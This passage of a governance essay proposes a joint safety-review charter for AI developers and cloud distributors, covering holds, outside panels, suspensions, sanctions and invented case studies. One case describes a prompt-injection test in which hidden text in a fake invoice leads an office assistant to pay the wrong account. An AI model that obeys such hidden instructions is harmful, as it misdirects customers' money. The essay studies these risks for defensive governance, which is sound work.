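6. *Holds (argument).* Either company can hold a release by describing the danger, attaching its evidence and stating what would resolve the problem. The hold also delays launches elsewhere until an outside panel answers. If a company misses the vote, the matter goes straight to the executives. Neither company may repeat an objection without new evidence. Written reasons make it harder to use safety as an excuse for delay.

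7. *Deadlines (contract practice).* Senior executives have three days to settle a hold, and the panel then has ten. If the panel is late, a substitute has five more. Fixed deadlines limit what either company can gain by stalling.

8. *Outside panel (studies).* The companies jointly appoint and pay three independent experts. The panel decides whether the model exceeds the annex's danger limit, which is higher than the review level, and whether the objecting company has found another serious danger that outside testers can reproduce. If both answers are no, the hold ends. If either answer is yes, or the panel cannot tell, the distributor may not deploy the model until both companies agree, and the developer may launch elsewhere only with written approval from its own safety committee. Standing panels have ended most construction disputes without arbitration.

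9. *Suspension (contract practice).* Either company can suspend a live model for safety reasons on servers it controls, and must carry out the other's written request to do so within four hours. Any committee member can order the first 24 hours, but an executive must approve anything longer. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar rule for staff who fear an imminent and extreme danger. An earlier approved model takes over, except for users whom the companies exempted before launch. Restoring the model takes both votes, and disputes follow the usual deadlines. Waiting for agreement before suspending would leave people exposed.

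10. *Incidents (contract practice).* Each company warns the other within four hours of learning about serious misuse or a serious failure, and sends the evidence within three days. The developer warns its other distributors the same day. Either company, and any employee, may report a danger to the authorities. An attack that works on one platform may work on all of them.

11. *Sanctions (argument).* A company that deploys without approval pays $10 million, and a distributor also waits four weeks for the developer's next model. If the company reports its own breach within two days of finding it, it pays a quarter of that sum and waits one week. Three serious breaches in a year allow the other company to end the contract. A moderate penalty is easier to believe than a threat to end the partnership over one test.

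12. *Publication (argument).* Both boards of directors receive the minutes within a week. Within 30 days, the companies publish the verdict, the panel's answers and the names of those who signed, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Nobody can question a decision they never hear about.

13. *Waivers (argument).* The panel also signs the charter, and the companies need its consent to skip a review or raise a danger limit. Otherwise, two companies that both wanted a launch could simply agree to ignore the rules.

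14. *Renewal (studies).* The committee can update the tests, but only authorised officers can change the rest of the charter. It expires after two years, though any holds and suspensions continue. Biotechnology partners often renegotiated one-sided deals when markets recovered, so it makes sense to plan for new terms.

### A borderline biology test

The companies and events in all five cases are invented. In the first case, the annex sets a danger limit of 60% on a 200-question test about laboratory work with dangerous viruses.

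| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer delivers a working copy and reports a score of 58% |
| 11 March | The distributor's own run gives 62%, so it holds the release |
| 14 March | The executives fail to agree |
| 24 March | The panel cannot tell whether the model exceeds the limit |
| 29 March | Both companies approve the model with a stricter biology filter |

The panel is right to be unsure. With 200 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points in either direction, at 95% confidence, so the two results don't conflict. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 9,200 questions, far more than experts could write in ten days.

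The panel could also ask how much the model adds to what people can already get, as Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale does. One of the scale's examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. The same result scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

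This comparison can mislead if every developer uses it. If each new model scores three points higher than the best one already on sale, no single release adds much, but four releases raise the best available score by 12 points. The annex should therefore also compare each model with a fixed older one.

The stricter filter settles the dispute but blocks some legitimate biologists. Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with Fable 5 when it set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

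The result is sensible but expensive. If each day of delay costs the developer $5 million, the 18 days after the vote cost $90 million. A distributor with a rival model could have caused the same delay by presenting the same honest evidence. A better annex would replace the single limit with a band, perhaps 55% to 65%, within which the developer could immediately release the model, with the stricter filter, to a limited number of users. The companies would have agreed to those terms before either knew which of them the terms would favour.

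### New tools for an approved model

On 1 June, a distributor tells the committee that it wants its office assistant, which runs on an approved model, to read customers' email and pay their invoices. Payments are hard to undo, so both companies must vote to approve the change. The developer tests the assistant and finds that hidden text in a fake invoice makes it pay the wrong account in 6% of attempts. On 11 June, the developer holds the release. The distributor adds a screen that asks the customer to confirm each payment, and after more tests both companies approve the change on 18 June.

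*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains why such a review needs both companies. Developers usually have more technical expertise, while companies that build products on their models can better understand how people will use them. Some risks are also easier to reduce in the model itself, so the developer should train its next model to ignore hidden instructions. If customers wrongly confirm one fake payment in ten, the confirmation screen will reduce the wrong payments from 1,000 fake invoices from 60 to six, but not to zero.

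Seventeen days is tolerable for payments but not for every new feature. A distributor that added one tool a week would need 52 reviews a year, and at least one would always be in progress. The charter avoids most of them by requiring only notice for actions that are easy to undo. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly recommends simple majorities for reversible decisions and larger ones for decisions that may be irreversible.

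Tools that would not need approval individually can be dangerous together. For example, a model that can read private files and visit websites could leak the files. The distributor's notice should therefore list every tool the model will have.

The charter fails when customers add their own tools. A business that rents the model through a cloud provider can connect it to its own payment system without telling either company. The companies can set default limits and watch for misuse, but no committee can review the software of thousands of customers.

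### Withdrawing a model that hospitals use

At 9:00 on 3 September, a developer confirms that a jailbreak lets almost anyone use a live model to attack computer networks. The model runs on the distributor's servers, so the developer asks the distributor in writing to suspend it. By 13:00, most customers are using the previous approved model. Anthropic uses a similar fallback for individual requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it.

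Forty hospitals use the suspended model to summarise patients' notes. Tests before the launch showed that the older model left out a drug allergy in three summaries per 1,000, and the newer model in one. At 20,000 summaries a day, switching to the older model would cause 40 more omissions daily. The companies therefore exempted the hospitals, provided that staff used the model only for a fixed summarising task, without tools or prompts of their own. On 4 September an executive extends the suspension for everyone else, and on 17 September both companies vote to restore the model with a new classifier.

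*Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommends this kind of preparation, in the form of a playbook that developers, regulators and cloud providers write together. But the exemption works only if the distributor knows which customers are hospitals. A hospital that gets the model through a software company may not be on the distributor's list, and would lose access along with everyone else. Distributors should require software companies to declare any use by hospitals.

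A government order could also override the exemption. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Commerce Department had set a 90-minute deadline before imposing the controls. Two weeks later, officials let some organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Having a list of essential users ready to send to the government might have shortened that wait.

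The four-hour limit is a guess at how to balance the danger of an attack against the disruption to users. A developer could abuse the procedure by inventing a safety reason to withdraw an old model that costs too much to run. The distributor could take that claim to the panel, but its customers might be without the model for 13 days before the panel answered.

### A hidden test

On 4 May, a distributor's product team starts testing an unapproved model on 300 outside users. It routes their prompts through ten staff accounts, so the daily report shows no outside accounts. On 20 May, an engineer tells the committee. The distributor stops the test the next day, pays $10 million and waits four weeks for the next model.

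The report should have counted prompts as well as accounts. If each tester sent 100 prompts a day, each staff account would have sent 3,000, too many to be one employee's work. A more careful team could have spread the prompts over hundreds of accounts, so the companies also need staff willing to speak up. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a contact point for whistleblowers, but only if employees trust it and know that it will protect them.

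The discount for self-reporting matters when managers discover the test before the developer does. Suppose the four-week wait would cost the distributor $12 million, for a total penalty of $22 million, and the developer has a 40% chance of finding out. Keeping quiet would then cost $8.8 million on average. If reporting only halved the penalty, it would cost $11 million, and the managers would probably keep quiet. The charter reduces the penalty to a quarter, so reporting costs $5.5 million and is cheaper than keeping quiet. In general, reporting is cheaper only if the share of the penalty that remains after a report is smaller than the chance of discovery.

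The charter has less influence over the team, because the company pays the penalty and the manager who hid the test may already have received a bonus for launching early. The charter also gives the 300 users no right to know that they tested an unapproved model, and it should require the distributor to tell them.

### Three distributors, three verdicts

Anthropic sells Claude through three large clouds, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud as well. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the company's review of every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI service. If other clouds do the same, they will sometimes disagree about the same model.

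Cloud providers can already offer the same model on different terms. Google's first preview of OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, admitted only invited customers and barred them from using the models in live products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview*. Microsoft was selling GPT-6 Astra more widely that month. Google may have set these limits only because it was launching a new service, but a customer who wanted to use the model in a live product could go to Microsoft.

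In the invented case, a developer gives cloud providers A, B and C the same evidence on 1 October. On 11 October, A approves the model, B puts it on hold because of a jailbreak, and C approves it only for customers whose identity C has checked. The three providers could organise their reviews in several ways.

| | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate committees | Each cloud decides with the developer | Rivals do not see each other's plans | Attackers can use the most lenient cloud |
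| One shared committee | All three clouds and the developer vote together | They pool evidence and reach one verdict | Rivals can delay each other's launches |
| Common minimum with local additions | Every cloud follows the same basic rules and may add stricter ones | No cloud can undercut the minimum | Somebody has to set the minimum |

Separate committees work well for accidents. A warning that B adds to medical answers protects B's users whatever A does. Separate committees work badly for deliberate misuse, because an attacker whom B turns away can open an account with A. A shared committee would prevent this, but it would create serious antitrust risks and let one cloud provider block the others' sales.

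The common minimum should therefore cover dangers that persist when a determined attacker moves from one cloud to another, including serious jailbreaks, stolen weights and help with biological weapons. Local additions can cover dangers that depend on a cloud's own products and customers. In the example, C can keep its identity checks without forcing A to adopt them.

*Ethics as a service* (2021) compares centralised and devolved governance of AI ethics in general and supports a mixed arrangement, with an independent board, a shared code and work by the practitioners themselves. It argues largely by analogy with cloud services, so it is weak evidence about competing distributors.

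Anthropic's jailbreak scale is a more practical model. The calculated score sets a minimum severity, and a reviewer may raise the rating but not lower it. If B's jailbreak scored "high" on the common scale, A could treat it as "critical" but not "medium". Each step up the scale is several times more serious than the last, so even a one-step disagreement matters.

The developer should put the same minimum in each contract. If all the distributors had to agree on it, the least cautious could keep it low by refusing to sign anything stricter. An independent panel should maintain the tests. Schuett and colleagues point out that an outside board working for several companies could build up more expertise and spread its costs. A small distributor could also rely on a shared panel more easily than it could hire its own specialists.

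Under this arrangement, B's objection goes to the shared panel on 14 October. On 24 October the panel confirms that others can reproduce the jailbreak. The developer describes the danger to A and C without revealing which cloud found it. A new classifier passes the common tests, and the model launches on all three clouds on 31 October. If the panel had found no serious danger, A and C could have launched on 24 October, and B could still have declined to sell the model.

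The launch is 20 days late, and such delays will be fairly common. If the three cloud providers' reviewers were as accurate as those in the earlier two-reviewer example, 97% of dangerous models would face at least one objection, but so would 27% of safe ones. The panel should hear all objections at once, because hearing three 13-day disputes one after another would take 39 days.

### Whether the developer's own control is enough

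A developer may not need a committee to stop its own model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress was still unsatisfactory in January. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and neither company gave a distributor a vote.

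This objection is strong when the developer runs the model and the distributor only resells access. The developer can switch the model off, see how people misuse it and improve the filters. A ten-day review by the distributor may still find something, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but the companies could get much of that benefit by giving outside testers early access.

The objection is weaker when the distributor has the model on its own servers. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post, argues that if OpenAI has to share its models with Microsoft, Microsoft's decisions may determine whether unsafe AI reaches the public, however careful OpenAI is. The post acknowledges that the extent of Microsoft's access was unclear, and that Microsoft probably didn't have complete access in real time. Even so, the Indian test of GPT-4 shows that the concern was reasonable.

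A developer that can halt a launch may still choose to release a model early when competitors are catching up, and its control over the launch gives the distributor no way to object. The full charter is therefore most useful when the distributor runs the model, adds powerful tools or depends on safety claims it cannot check. For simple resale from the developer's servers, incident reports and access to the outside panel may be enough.

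### Whether two companies will approve everything

A committee of employees may approve models too readily when both companies profit from a launch. An apparent counterexample came in June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive told the US government about a flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5, even though Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and sold its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) noted that this raised the question of why a major investor would harm the company.

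The episode shows that a partner who shares revenue may still speak up, but it proves little about committees. Amazon also competed with Anthropic, so their interests only partly matched. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, so he may simply have thought the danger was serious.

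The objection is most convincing for a distributor that has no model of its own and depends on one developer, because it has little reason to delay a product it needs to sell. The charter's outside panel helps only if somebody asks it a question, and two satisfied companies may never do so. The panel should therefore examine a random sample of unanimous approvals as well. If it examined one in five, and the two companies approved ten dangerous models, it would have an 89% chance of examining at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That might not stop the first dangerous launch, so the panel should also examine every model that comes close to a danger limit.

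### Whether a committee spreads the blame

After an accident, the developer could point out that the distributor approved the model, and the distributor could reply that it relied on the developer's tests. Schuett and colleagues warn of a related problem with ethics boards. If other teams rely on the board's work, they may assess risks less thoroughly themselves. The second review would then partly replace the first, and the company might end up no safer.

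A company can have a risk committee without making anyone responsible for a particular risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 90% for having a management risk committee and 75% for its rules on whether to proceed with a model, but zero for naming people responsible for each risk. Although these scores measure what the company wrote in its framework and not how well its committee worked, they are a good reason for a charter to require a named person responsible for each risk as well as committee votes.

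The charter requires one person from each company to sign every approval, and their names are published. This makes it harder to avoid responsibility for a joint decision. A company could still choose a junior employee to sign, so the signatory should have the authority to stop the launch. Each approval should also name who is responsible for the model's abilities, the product's filters and the monitoring after launch.

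Members can also resign in protest at a bad process. Nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned publicly after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Employees on a joint committee would risk much more by resigning, because they might lose their main job. The outside panel could protest more easily, so its contract should let it announce that it has resigned over a safety dispute.

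### Whether only governments can bind the companies

Schuett and colleagues concede that even a binding decision by an outside ethics board cannot force a company to obey. At worst, legally, the company owes money for breaking its contract. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a board that an act of Congress would empower to permit or forbid actions. A joint review body has no such power and cannot bind a rival developer that never signed the charter.

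Governments can bind everyone, but so far they have mostly relied on cooperation. The June 2026 presidential order on voluntary review gives American officials up to 30 days to vet the most advanced models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not want the customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6 to become the long-term default. Three months later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models.

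In the Fable 5 ban, by contrast, the government had the power to act but used it within hours and without a published procedure. Anthropic afterwards called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The objection that a contract cannot replace law is therefore right, but a law could take years to pass, and the companies can sign a charter now.

A joint body could also make regulation easier to apply. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, with duties that include security and record-keeping. A distributor that already kept deployment records and had the power to suspend a model could carry out an official order faster. The law would still have to regulate the distributor, which might otherwise enforce the rules more strictly against competitors' models than against its own.

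Neither a charter nor cloud regulation reaches every model. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys proposals to govern AI through intermediaries such as cloud providers and concludes that they are necessary but insufficient. Once anyone can download a capable model and run it on their own computers, no distributor or committee can suspend or recall it.
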